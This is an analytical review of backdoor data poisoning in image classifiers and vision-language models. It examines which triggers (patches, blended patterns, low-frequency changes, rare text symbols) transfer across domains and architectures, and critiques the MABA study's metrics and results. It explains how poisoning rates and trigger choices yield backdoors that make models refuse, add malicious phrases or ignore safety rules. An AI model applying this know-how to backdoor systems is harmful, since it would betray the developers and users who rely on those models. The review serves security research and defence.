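# Why some data-poisoning triggers transfer across images and models: patches, low-frequency patterns and rare text symbols

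## Poisoned triggers and the different meanings of transfer

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, but otherwise works as its users expect. Attackers usually create backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration, with a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign carried a special sticker. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists backdoors in text classifiers, malware detectors, translation systems and game-playing agents.

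Some triggers keep working when the images change or when someone trains a different model on the same data, while others stop working. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, proposed that a trigger generalises better when it doesn't depend on a particular kind of data or model design. If so, simple patches and rare text symbols should transfer well. The same reasoning would apply to low-frequency patterns, which are smooth changes of brightness or colour across an image.

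### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labelled photographs of ten kinds of animal, 1,000 of each. An attacker picks 50 of the photographs that don't show cats, adds a small yellow square to each, and changes their labels to "cat". The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) writes this rate as ρ = |I_p| / N, where I_p is the set of poisoned examples and N is the size of the training set.

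Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions depart from the labels. For the 9,950 untouched photographs, ears, fur and outline predict the label well. For the other 50, these features indicate a horse, but the label is "cat". Only those 50 pictures contain the yellow square. Adjusting the weights so that the square pushes the prediction towards "cat" therefore lowers the loss on those pictures and barely changes it on the rest. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* gives a similar explanation and adds that the model comes to rely on the trigger because it is easy to learn.

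Gu and colleagues compared the result to two networks side by side. One classifies the animal, the other detects the square, and a last step lets the second override the first. An attacker generally cannot add a second network, because the developer chooses the model's design, so a single set of weights has to do both tasks.

The model may not learn the rule "yellow square means cat", because many rules fit the fifty examples equally well. It may instead learn to respond to any bright spot, to a yellow square only in one corner, or to a yellow square only against the kind of background found in photographs. These rules give different predictions only on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the disagreement about which triggers generalise is about which of these rules a model tends to learn.

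The attacker in the example changed the labels, making it a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so the attacker would put the yellow square on 50 photographs of actual cats. The model then has less need to learn the square, because it can already predict the label from whiskers and ears. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

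Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. The first is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The developer tests the model on 1,000 new photographs, 100 of each animal, and it names 930 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The second is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that give the attacker's output. When someone adds the yellow square to the 900 test photographs that show no cat, the model calls 855 of them cats, so the ASR is 95%.

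Leaving out the 100 real cats matters because a model with no backdoor would otherwise score close to 10% just by recognising cats. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) makes this exclusion in its definition of ASR, while the wording in *Backdoor Learning*, a widely used survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), allows either choice.

Clean accuracy also needs a baseline. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports the clean accuracy drop, the gap in accuracy on clean images between the poisoned model and one trained without poison. A small gap keeps the backdoor hidden, because a developer who tests on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong. For the same reason, NIST's glossary requires a trigger to be rare in the normal operating environment. If the trigger were a yellow square and users often photographed their pets beside yellow squares, the model would make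 visible mistakes and somebody would investigate.

### Static, content-aware and model-adaptive triggers

Liang and colleagues sort triggers by what the attacker needs in order to make them. A static trigger is one fixed pattern, the same for every input and chosen without reference to a model. The yellow square is static, and so is a fixed sentence added to every question. For images the operation is a plain overwrite:

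triggered image = image ⊙ (1 − mask) + pattern ⊙ mask

The mask is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

A content-aware trigger is a pattern computed from the input it is added to. For instance, an attacker might rewrite every question in an archaic style, so that the style is the trigger and the words that carry it differ between questions. A model-adaptive trigger is optimised against a particular model. For example, a search algorithm might tune a patch of coloured noise until one classifier responds to it strongly. Li and colleagues warn that optimised triggers usually generalise poorly because they overfit to one model's structure or to its state at one moment.

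These classes describe how a pattern was made, which is not always visible in the pattern itself. For example, once a search has tuned a string of characters against one model, that string is as fixed as any other. Terminology also varies. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses "static" for any trigger that stays the same across inputs, which would include the tuned patch.

Liang and colleagues' classification casts doubt on the claim that patches, low-frequency patterns and rare symbols succeed because they don't depend on the image or the model. They classify the low-frequency attack they tested as content-aware, and GCG, a search method whose success they credit to rare symbols, as model-adaptive. Of the three examples, they classify only the patch as static.

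### Five claims under one word

When researchers write that a trigger "transfers", they may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What changes | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| It works on any input to one model | Only the individual input | Add the trigger to unseen inputs from the same source as the training data and measure ASR |
| Domain transfer | The kind of input | Train on poisoned photographs, then measure ASR on triggered drawings |
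| Architecture transfer | The design of the model | Train models of several designs on the same poisoned dataset and measure ASR in each |
| Persistence | The weights, through later training | Measure ASR in one model before and after further training on clean data |
| Distillation transfer | The model, which now learns from another model's outputs | Train a student on a backdoored teacher's outputs and measure ASR in the student |

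Transfer across inputs to a single model is the easiest kind to achieve, and most of the high success rates in the literature refer to it. It does not imply transfer across domains, since a patch can work on every photograph and still fail on other kinds of images. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a model trained with the patch on pictures redrawn in an Expressionist style responded to it on only 7.68% of ordinary photographs.

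A backdoor trigger transfers between architectures through the poisoned dataset, and each new model has to learn the trigger from that data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes backdoor triggers as "input- and model-agnostic" and explains that the same trigger can fool any *poisoned* model. A model that never saw the poisoned photographs, whatever its design, has not learned to label a horse with a yellow square as a cat.

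For that reason, a trigger made for one model can still work on another. In *Imperio* (2024), a generator developed to control a ResNet18, a common image classifier, produced the triggers. They also had a high success rate on a VGG16, a network of quite different design, when it was trained from scratch on data containing them. The triggers evidently didn't have to be designed independently of the model to transfer in that case. Triggers that are independent of the model can also work better on some models than on others. Abad and colleagues tried the same simple patches on four architectures and found that AlexNet was harder to poison than the other three.

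Persistence concerns whether a backdoor survives when a single set of weights is retrained. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. That figure counts errors of any kind, rather than how often the model gave the output the attacker wanted, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Survival also depends heavily on how much of the model the developer retrains. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a basic backdoor could survive when only the final layer was retrained, but was virtually eliminated when the whole network was.

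*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, shows the same pattern and also shows that an attack that survives retraining may not transfer across datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the BadNets patch had an ASR of 72.4%. Partial retraining left it at 72.3% and full retraining cut it to 30.4%. An attack designed to survive retraining kept 95.3%. The benchmark also took backdoored models from ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, and reused them on CIFAR-10. There the order reversed, with the patch reaching 77.0% and the more durable attack 10.0%, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The two experiments used triggers of different transparency, so attacks can be compared within each experiment but not across the two. Even so, the reversal is hard to explain if transferability is a single quality. *TrojanZoo* suggests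 that stronger attacks transfer poorly because they fit their training data too closely, but does not test this directly.

Persistence is also not evidence of architecture transfer because some attackers edit a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data, as Li and colleagues describe. Such a backdoor might survive a lot of retraining, but there is no poisoned dataset that could teach it to a second model.

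Distillation trains a student, often a smaller model, to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains why a backdoor that works perfectly in the teacher may never reach the student. If the student's training inputs are clean, they don't contain an artificial trigger, so the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it. If the inputs do contain the trigger, the student could have learned the backdoor from those examples without the teacher.

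*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) separates the two possibilities by using reference students to measure how much of the backdoor can be learned from the poisoned data alone. In the Llama and Gemma families of language models, the references learned one form of backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did. In Qwen, where the student was the smallest, the teacher was essential. The paper also subtracts the average response to control inputs from the response to the exact trigger, so a student that gives the attacker's output to all sorts of prompts is not counted as having inherited a precise backdoor.

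### Why adversarial perturbations are different

A search for evidence on these questions also turns up a larger literature on adversarial examples. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Typically, an attacker searches for a small change to one image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Nobody has tampered with the model's training. Gu and colleagues called such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models".

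In a poisoning attack, the attacker first picks a trigger, such as the yellow square, and the model then learns during training to associate it with a label. Li and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to differences between how models and humans behave. They attribute backdoors to neural networks' excessive capacity to learn, which lets them learn a connection between trigger and label that has nothing to do with the task.

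The number of inputs a pattern affects is a less reliable way to tell adversarial perturbations from backdoor triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that an adversarial perturbation is usually made for one input, while a backdoor trigger works on any. But researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. NIST reports that these carry over between architectures, which suggests that different models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Universal perturbations therefore resemble transferable triggers, but the likely reason they transfer is what the models learned from clean data. There is no reason to expect two models to respond alike to a yellow square unless both have trained on poisoned photographs. So evidence that low-frequency adversarial perturbations transfer well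 would not show that low-frequency triggers do. Model-adaptive triggers fall in between, because the attacker starts from what a model already computes and then reinforces it through poisoning.

A defence against adversarial examples may also help against backdoors, but each combination of defence and attack needs its own test. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, is among the best-established protections against adversarial examples. In the experiments of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it also defeated a backdoor. The trigger succeeded every time after ordinary training on poisoned data, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider set of tests, in which the outcome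 depended on the type of adversarial example used in training. Spatial adversarial examples, for instance, gave notable protection against patches. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial training seemed to increase the risk from backdoors.

The two phenomena also overlap somewhat. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", small patterns that behave like triggers in models nobody is known to have poisoned. Some reached an ASR above 70% even in models with a mild form of adversarial training. A high ASR alone therefore doesn't show that poisoning taught a model its trigger. It needs to be compared with the ASR in a twin model of the same design, trained on the same data without the poison. If the yellow square makes the poisoned model classify 855 of 900 photographs as cats, but the twin only 9, the poison accounts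 for nearly all of the effect. If the twin classifies 600 of them as cats, the clean model was already vulnerable to the square.

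## Independence from images and models

Even when poisoning accounts for nearly all of a trigger's effect, the model learned that trigger from one set of images. Attackers often can't obtain the data that users will later give the model, so they have to poison a substitute. Liang and colleagues designed their study around this mismatch. Their results support only part of their claim that independence helps a trigger generalise.

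### Ten attacks on OpenFlamingo

The researchers mainly targeted OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model from 2023 that answers questions about pictures. It joins an image encoder to a language model of about one billion parameters, compared with seven billion for the models in later benchmarks. The researchers poisoned the data for instruction tuning, in which a developer trains a ready-made model on sample questions and answers, to make the model describe a banana that wasn't in the picture.

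Four of the ten attacks use static triggers. BadNets pastes a small patch of noise into the picture, and Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. For text, TextBadNets inserts short meaningless strings of letters, and AddSent inserts a fixed sentence. Three attacks are content-aware. These are LowFrequency, WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and StyleBkd, which rewrites the question in an archaic style. The remaining three are model-adaptive. InputAware trains a generator to make a trigger for each picture, GCG searches for a string of characters, and DualKey combines an optimised patch with extra words in the question.

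To create a change of domain, the researchers altered the training data but not the test data. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, redrew the training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style. The researchers instructed it to use cold, muted colours for the "Realism" pictures, so these were not ordinary photographs. In four other versions of the training data, a language model shortened the questions, lengthened the questions, shortened the answers or lengthened the answers. The test pictures came from COCO and Flickr30K, two standard collections of captioned photographs.

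The researchers also measured how far each version had moved from the original. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and compared the distributions of scores before and after the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures this difference, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The two largest values were 0.604 and 0.597. These evidently belong to the two image styles, since the researchers report that the pictures shifted most. By this measure the two styles are almost equally far from the original, although the researchers later attribute worse results under Realism to a greater mismatch.

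When the domain stayed the same, every image attack had an attack success rate above 76% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and Blended reached 97.62% on COCO and 99.50% on Flickr30K. The tests with changed domains therefore use triggers that OpenFlamingo can learn.

### Calculating ASR-G

Liang and colleagues introduced ASR-G to express how well a backdoor carries over from the attacker's data to the user's. If A is the ASR on the attacker's data and U the ASR on the user's data, the published formula is:

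ASR-G = min[1 + (A − U) / max(A, U), 1]

Suppose the yellow square from the earlier example works on 95% of the attacker's pictures and 19% of the user's. The formula gives 1 + 76/95 = 1.8, which the cap reduces to 1, so a trigger that mostly fails on the user's pictures would get a perfect score. Reversing the difference gives 1 + (19 − 95)/95 = 0.20, which is U/A. The preprint has the same sign as the conference version, but the reported scores fit the reversed formula, so the score is best read as U/A, capped at 1. For example, BadNets had an ASR of 7.68% on COCO after training on Expressionist pictures, and its ASR-G is 0.08.

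It is also unclear which ASR was used for A. By the paper's definition, A is the ASR on the attacker's data, which here would be the restyled pictures. But the InputAware scores imply the same A under both styles, about 54% on COCO and about 49% on Flickr30K. Two models trained on different restyled data would be unlikely to match so closely. More likely, A is the ASR on the same test photographs after training on unaltered data. ASR-G would then measure how much of a trigger's usual effect remains after the change in training data.

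Because ASR-G is a ratio, a weak attack can score well if its ASR barely changes. StyleBkd had an ASR of 23.52% on Flickr30K after training on shortened questions, yet its ASR-G was 0.93. With lengthened questions its ASR was 13.44%, and the supplement lists an ASR-G of 0.01. Using the same baseline as for shortened questions would give about 0.53, so the listed score is probably an error. The ASR itself therefore matters as much as the ratio.

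### Results with restyled images

The six attacks that use an image trigger gave these results at a 5% poisoning rate. ASR is for COCO, and ASR-G is the mean over COCO and Flickr30K.

| Attack | Class | Expressionism: ASR | Expressionism: ASR-G | Realism: ASR | Realism: ASR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Static | 99.20% | 0.99 | 98.42% | 0.98 |
| BadNets | Static | 7.68% | 0.11 | 14.32% | 0.18 |
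| LowFrequency | Content-aware | 51.48% | 0.73 | 1.00% | 0.01 |
| WaNet | Content-aware | 0.84% | 0.01 | 0.86% | 0.01 |
| InputAware | Model-adaptive | 32.70% | 0.39 | 7.50% | 0.16 |
| DualKey | Model-adaptive | 97.36% | 1.00 | 39.94% | 0.54 |

When designing their own attack, Liang and colleagues named simple patches, low-frequency components and special symbols as effective patterns. Here, the patch fails under both Expressionism and Realism, and the low-frequency pattern loses part of its effect under Expressionism and nearly all of it under Realism. Liang and colleagues cite the high ASR that both patterns achieved on unaltered data, but that result doesn't show that the patterns transfer across domains.

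Training on restyled images weakened most of the triggers much more than it weakened the model's captioning. Scores on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones, stayed around 83 on COCO, compared with about 87 after tuning on the original data. However, the model no longer responded reliably to a patch in an ordinary photograph.

An attack's class doesn't explain the results well. Averaged over both styles, ASR-G is 0.57 for the static triggers, 0.52 for the model-adaptive ones and 0.19 for the content-aware ones. The two static triggers, Blended and BadNets, differ from each other far more than the static and model-adaptive averages do. Under Expressionism alone, the model-adaptive triggers did better than the static ones, 0.70 against 0.55.

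The LowFrequency trigger may be in the wrong class. According to the supplement, the attack applied a change of fixed size, position and strength to each picture, which seems to fit the paper's definition of a static trigger. Moving it into the static class would lower that class's average to 0.50, just below the model-adaptive average. The pattern may also not have been low-frequency. The supplement puts the change at the far corner of its window, and if that position refers to frequency components, as is usual in such attacks, the change was made at the highest frequency in the window.

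A smaller test used four common kinds of image damage instead of artistic styles. Blended also held up here, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00 with added noise, motion blur, altered brightness and snow. LowFrequency scored 0.03 with noise and with snow, 0.14 with altered brightness and 0.50 with blur. InputAware scored between 0.22 and 0.24 on all four.

### Mixing restyled and original pictures

The failure of BadNets challenged the paper's explanation, so a follow-up experiment mixed restyled training data with the original data in different proportions. The table gives the ASR on COCO for the patch and the low-frequency trigger.

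| Restyled share of training data | BadNets, Expressionism | BadNets, Realism | LowFrequency, Expressionism | LowFrequency, Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.52% | 99.50% | 90.52% | 90.50% |
| 60% | 99.22% | 93.76% | 92.72% | 91.66% |
| 90% | 92.63% | 85.96% | 90.08% | 76.70% |
| 98% | 87.56% | 44.50% | 76.72% | 66.90% |
| 100% | 7.68% | 14.32% | 51.48% | 1.00% |

With 2% of original data in the Expressionist mix, the patch's attack success rate rises from 7.68% to 87.56%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the initial failure comes from the model not separating the patch from the style of the surrounding pictures, rather than from a flaw in the patch itself.

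That explanation is plausible, because fully restyled data cannot teach the model that style is irrelevant. As with the yellow square, the model could learn a narrower rule than the attacker intended, in this case "patch on an Expressionist picture means banana". The rule the model learns may therefore depend on the image, even though the attacker makes and pastes the patch without looking at it.

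The recovery is weaker evidence of domain transfer than it seems. If the 5% poisoning rate applied evenly across the mix, about one training example in a thousand was an original photograph with the patch, and the model could have learned the patch directly from those examples. In a separate test with 350,000 varied training examples, a poisoning rate of 0.2% was enough for the patch to reach an ASR of 81.32% on COCO. An experiment in which all the original photographs were clean would show whether the model can learn to ignore style without seeing the patch in both domains.

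The low-frequency trigger also recovered. Under Realism, its ASR on COCO rose from 1.00% to 66.90% with 2% of original data, a larger gain than the patch's. This is evidence against the claim that BadNets outperforms the content-aware attacks in mixed data. WaNet's ASR, however, was only about 1% in both 98% mixes.

The results for DualKey are erratic. Its ASR on COCO was 91.20% with 80% Realist data, 1.24% with 98% and 39.94% with 100%. Each value comes with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated training runs. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little, but the gap between Blended and BadNets on fully restyled data is too large and consistent to dismiss.

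### Does independence make a trigger generalise?

Liang and colleagues conclude from these results that a trigger generalises better if it is distinctive and doesn't rely on a model's gradients or on features of one data distribution. Gradients measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in the input.

1. Blended, a static trigger, kept an ASR above 96% on both test sets under both styles.
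2. WaNet and LowFrequency, which the authors class as content-aware, had almost no effect under Realism.
3. DualKey's optimised trigger did very well under Expressionism but lost almost half of its effect under Realism.
4. BadNets failed even though it is static, while GCG's strings of special characters succeeded, so a trigger must also be distinctive.

BadNets shows that independence is not sufficient. GCG suggests that it isn't necessary either, since its strings come from a search that uses a model's gradients. GCG acknowledges this in its supplement and argues that the strings were still effective because special characters are rare in the training data. GCG therefore supports distinctiveness or rarity as an explanation, but not independence.

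GCG's strings are arguably model-adaptive in name only. The method normally searches for text that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, a goal unrelated to bananas, and the finished string works like any other inserted text. If so, GCG's results are weak evidence about optimised triggers, and the comparison still doesn't show that independence caused GCG's success.

The text experiments support special symbols less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. After training on shortened or lengthened questions, five of the six text triggers had an ASR between 96.93% and 100% on Flickr30K. These five included meaningless letters and a plain English sentence as well as GCG's symbols. Only StyleBkd did badly. With so many results near the maximum, the test can't show that symbols transfer better than other inserted text.

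The difference was much larger when the researchers used fewer poisoned examples and kept the domain the same. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, GCG reached over 99% with six characters, whereas TextBadNets reached 4.78% with six and 54.38% with twelve. AddSent reached 51.28%. The symbols were easier to learn from a few examples, but this comparison does not test whether they work in a new domain. The researchers suggest that the symbols are rare in training data but do not report how often they occur.

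Distinctiveness might explain more than independence does, but the study doesn't measure it separately. It infers from the patch's failure that the patch was not distinctive enough, after arguing from the mixing experiment that the patch's pattern was not at fault. If a trigger counts as distinctive only once it has generalised, distinctiveness can't predict which triggers will generalise.

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor can succeed when its trigger moves pictures far from clean ones in the image encoder's feature space, the set of numbers the encoder uses to represent a picture. The triggered pictures form a new group that the model learns to link to the target text, so they don't have to resemble the attacker's target. A researcher could measure the distance between triggered and clean pictures before training and then check whether it predicts transfer.

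However, the distance depends on the encoder, so a pattern that stands out in one model might not stand out in another. Wang and colleagues optimise their triggers against the encoder and report that the attack generalises well across datasets. If so, a trigger tuned to a model can still work on new data.

### Competition with ordinary content

Liang and colleagues also conclude that a trigger competes with the ordinary content of a picture for influence over the model's answer, and that backdoors generalise better when the model relies less on that content.

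This idea came from the unexpected finding that changing the pictures or questions in the training data usually weakened the backdoors, while changing the answers often strengthened them. The researchers used CLIP to compare how well pictures and texts matched in clean and triggered examples. For InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, whose attack success rates rose, the match fell more for clean examples than for triggered ones. For StyleBkd, which failed, it fell more for triggered examples.

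Maps of which image regions influenced the poisoned model also seemed to fit this explanation. When an ordinary photograph had a patch on it, the model trained on Expressionist pictures still responded to the patch, but it responded more to other parts of the scene. The authors think Blended avoids this problem because it weakens the ordinary content across the whole image.

The comparison of matching scores covers only four attacks and shows an association, not a cause. One of the four, InputAware, also behaved differently on the two test sets. The paper highlights its improvement on COCO after training on shortened answers, but on Flickr30K the same change left it with an ASR of 26.11% and an ASR-G of 0.54, compared with 78.81% and 1.00 for lengthened answers. The supplement suggests that short answers weaken the link between image triggers and text, but that doesn't explain the improvement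 on COCO.

Blended may also succeed for reasons unrelated to competition. Its pattern covers the whole picture, so it gives the model more evidence than a small patch does, and part of it remains visible whatever the picture contains. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, found that attention concentrated on a patch but spread out across a blended pattern. It suggests that the model can respond to a blended trigger after detecting only part of it. An experiment that tested competition separately would have to dim the ordinary content while keeping the trigger's size and strength the same.

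Research on attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh the parts of its input against each other, supports the general idea more directly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found that in backdoored text classifiers, attention shifts from the words that carry the meaning to the trigger. Removing the components responsible made the classifiers more accurate on triggered inputs, which suggests that the shift helps cause the error. The triggers in the examples include "entirely" and "completely", so a trigger doesn't have to be an odd symbol to have this effect.

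For vision-language models, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the trigger's effect to an abnormal redistribution of attention between image and text rather than to low-level visual patterns. If so, a trigger's appearance may matter less than how the model has learned to weigh it. But a trigger could dominate attention in one domain and not in another, so these findings don't settle whether attention explains transfer between domains.

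### The combined attack

Liang and colleagues used both conclusions to design an attack called MABA, which puts a simple coloured mark over parts of the picture that matter for the answer. They chose an oval mark partly because of research on shape bias. A variant, MABA*, also adds special symbols to the question. They tested both versions on OpenFlamingo and two other vision-language models, Otter and BLIP-2.

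The published results appear to have the labels for the two styles reversed, since the scores listed under Realism match the main results for Expressionism and vice versa. All five printed means also differ from the averages of their rows, though rounding could explain the 0.001 gap for Blended. The table below swaps the labels and gives both the printed and recalculated means. Each pair of scores is ASR-G for Expressionism, then Realism.

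| Attack | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Printed mean | Recalculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| BadNets | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA* | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |

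The headline improvement of 36.4% is the difference in percentage points between the printed mean ASR-G for BadNets and MABA, not a relative increase. Recalculation reduces it to 34.5 points, which is still large. But Blended, one of the oldest and simplest attacks in the study, generalises better than either version of MABA. The authors argue for MABA on the grounds that it is harder to notice.

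MABA's success also fits poorly with the claim about independence. Its oval is fixed, but the attack computes the oval's position from the content of each picture, which makes it content-aware by the paper's own definition. MABA also differs from BadNets in both mark and placement, so comparing the two can't show which difference helped.

The experiments cover three models, but Otter adds little independent evidence about whether triggers work across architectures. It is derived from OpenFlamingo and, in these experiments, has the same image encoder and language model. The two models' scores never differ by more than 0.03. The comparison with BLIP-2 is more informative, and there MABA and MABA* score 0.26 at most.

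BLIP-2's scores are hard to interpret. BadNets scores 0.94 under Expressionism but 0.01 under Realism. No other attack shows such a large gap on this model, so the 0.94 may be a misprint. The comparison gives no attack success rates, so Blended's scores of 0.98 could come from a strong attack or from a weak one that stayed equally weak.

The authors suspect that BLIP-2 resists poisoning because instruction tuning changes fewer of its parameters. To test this, they tuned only 0.003 billion parameters of another model, LLaVA, compared with 1.047 billion in OpenFlamingo. No attack on LLaVA, including Blended, exceeded an ASR of 3.2%. If the amount of tuning can defeat Blended, the trigger that generalises best, then differences between models may depend more on how developers trained them than on the triggers. The number of tuned parameters can't be the only factor, though. In *BackdoorVLM*,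 a patch still reached an ASR of between 82.3% and 99.6% at a poisoning rate of 5% with LoRA, which trains added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The paper's other headline figure, an ASR of 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, comes from the test that mixed 350,000 examples from several sources and domains. On COCO, only Blended and MABA* exceeded 97%. MABA reached 95.32%, BadNets 81.32% and LowFrequency 76.52%. A training set that already contains many kinds of pictures is a much easier setting than one restyled throughout, so the 97% figure isn't evidence that the attacks still work after a severe change of domain.

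### Later tests on other models

*BackdoorVLM* tests twelve attacks on two newer models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. The attacks aim to make the models do five things when a trigger is present: refuse to answer, add a malicious phrase, ignore safety rules, mistake a car for a banana, or describe a different picture altogether. The study did not restyle the training data, so it tests how well the same triggers work in different models, not domain transfer.

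At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the noise patch mostly failed. Its attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 0% for both refusals and malicious phrases. Its best result there was 32.3%, for ignoring safety rules, but the poisoned model ignored them 26.1% of the time even without the trigger. At about 5%, the patch reached 99.0% for refusals and at least 65.4% for every other behaviour, so it can work on this model but needs more poisoned examples than some other triggers do.

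Blended did better but depended heavily on the model. Its ASR ranged from 70.2% to 97.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 29.9% to 72.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap between models for WaNet. In their single-trigger tests, it reached about 84% on MiniGPT-v2, another vision-language model, but between 0% and 3.3% on LLaVA-1.5, even though its warp isn't optimised against either model. Blended scored at least 95.6% on both.

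Text triggers were more reliable in *BackdoorVLM*. A single invented word reached at least 98.4% on both models for four of the five behaviours, and between 73.0% and 77.5% for confusing cars with bananas. When an attack combined text and image triggers, the models learned mainly the text. With MABA*, the text part alone produced a refusal every time on both models, while the image part alone never did. The image part reached at most 8.3% across all five behaviours.

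This offers another explanation for MABA*'s perfect scores on OpenFlamingo and Otter. Liang and colleagues restyled the pictures in that test but left the symbols in the question unchanged. If those models also relied mainly on the text, the test would provide little evidence of whether the image trigger survived. DualKey complicates this explanation, because it also adds words to the question and still lost much of its effect under Realism. Testing each part of MABA* alone on restyled data would show how much each contributes.

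*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has no access to the model's original training data and uses data from a different distribution. But the method, VLOOD, also relies on a specially designed training loss, so the attacker has to control the training process as well as the data. The backdoor may therefore work across domains because of the training method, whereas the attackers in the OpenFlamingo study could only supply poisoned examples.

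## Rarity in the training data, stated exactly

Liang and colleagues explained their results partly by the triggers' rarity and distinctiveness, but they measured neither property before training. Two statistical theories define rarity in a way that researchers can check in advance. A trigger is rare if it moves inputs to a region where clean data have low density, so that few clean examples contradict the poisoned label.

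### A trigger as a shift in one dimension

Suppose a single number describes each input, and the clean values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0. The trigger adds 0.5. If the standard deviation of the clean values is 1, the clean and triggered groups mostly overlap, and a model that puts its boundary at the midpoint, 0.25, misclassifies about 40% of each group. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same trigger moves an input by five standard deviations, and the same boundary misclassifies about 0.6% of each group.

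Those error rates assume groups of equal size, but poisoned examples are usually a small minority. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned, and consider inputs near 0.5, the centre of the triggered group. With a standard deviation of 1, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones there by about 17 to 1, so a model that fits the data well will mostly learn the clean labels. With a standard deviation of 0.1, poisoned examples outnumber clean ones there by about 14,000 to 1, so the training data contains almost no evidence against the attacker's label.

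Rarity in this sense depends on the dataset as well as the trigger. A yellow square may be rare in photographs of animals but common in photographs of parcels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that without structural information about the training distribution, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every cat in a collection wore a yellow tag, no one could tell from the data alone whether an attacker had put the tags there.

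### What determines the error

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to inputs with many dimensions. An input x is a list of numbers, either pixel values or features that a network has computed, and its label is 0 or 1. The attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ by adding a fixed vector η to x and setting the label to 0. The learner then estimates the probability that an input has label 1.

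With unlimited data, an ideal learner's estimate would be:

P(label 1 at x) = (1 − ρ) · d₁(x) / [(1 − ρ) · d(x) + ρ · t(x)]

Here d(x) is the density of all clean examples at x, d₁(x) is the part of it that comes from examples with label 1, and t(x) is the density of triggered examples. The attacker wants the estimate to be 0 at triggered inputs. It is close to 0 wherever d₁(x) is small compared with ρ · t(x). This condition states exactly what it means for clean data not to conflict with the poison.

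The formula contains the three factors that, according to Wang and colleagues, determine the outcome:

- the poisoning rate
- the trigger's size and direction
- the distribution of the clean data

The backdoor is weak if there is too little poison, but too much can damage clean accuracy. A larger trigger moves poisoned examples further from clean ones, which strengthens the backdoor and limits the damage to clean accuracy. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest.

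The theory also limits how large the error can be. If the loss is the absolute difference between the estimated and correct probabilities, the bounds reduce to:

error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + T) / ρ

error on clean inputs ≤ (R + T) / (1 − ρ)

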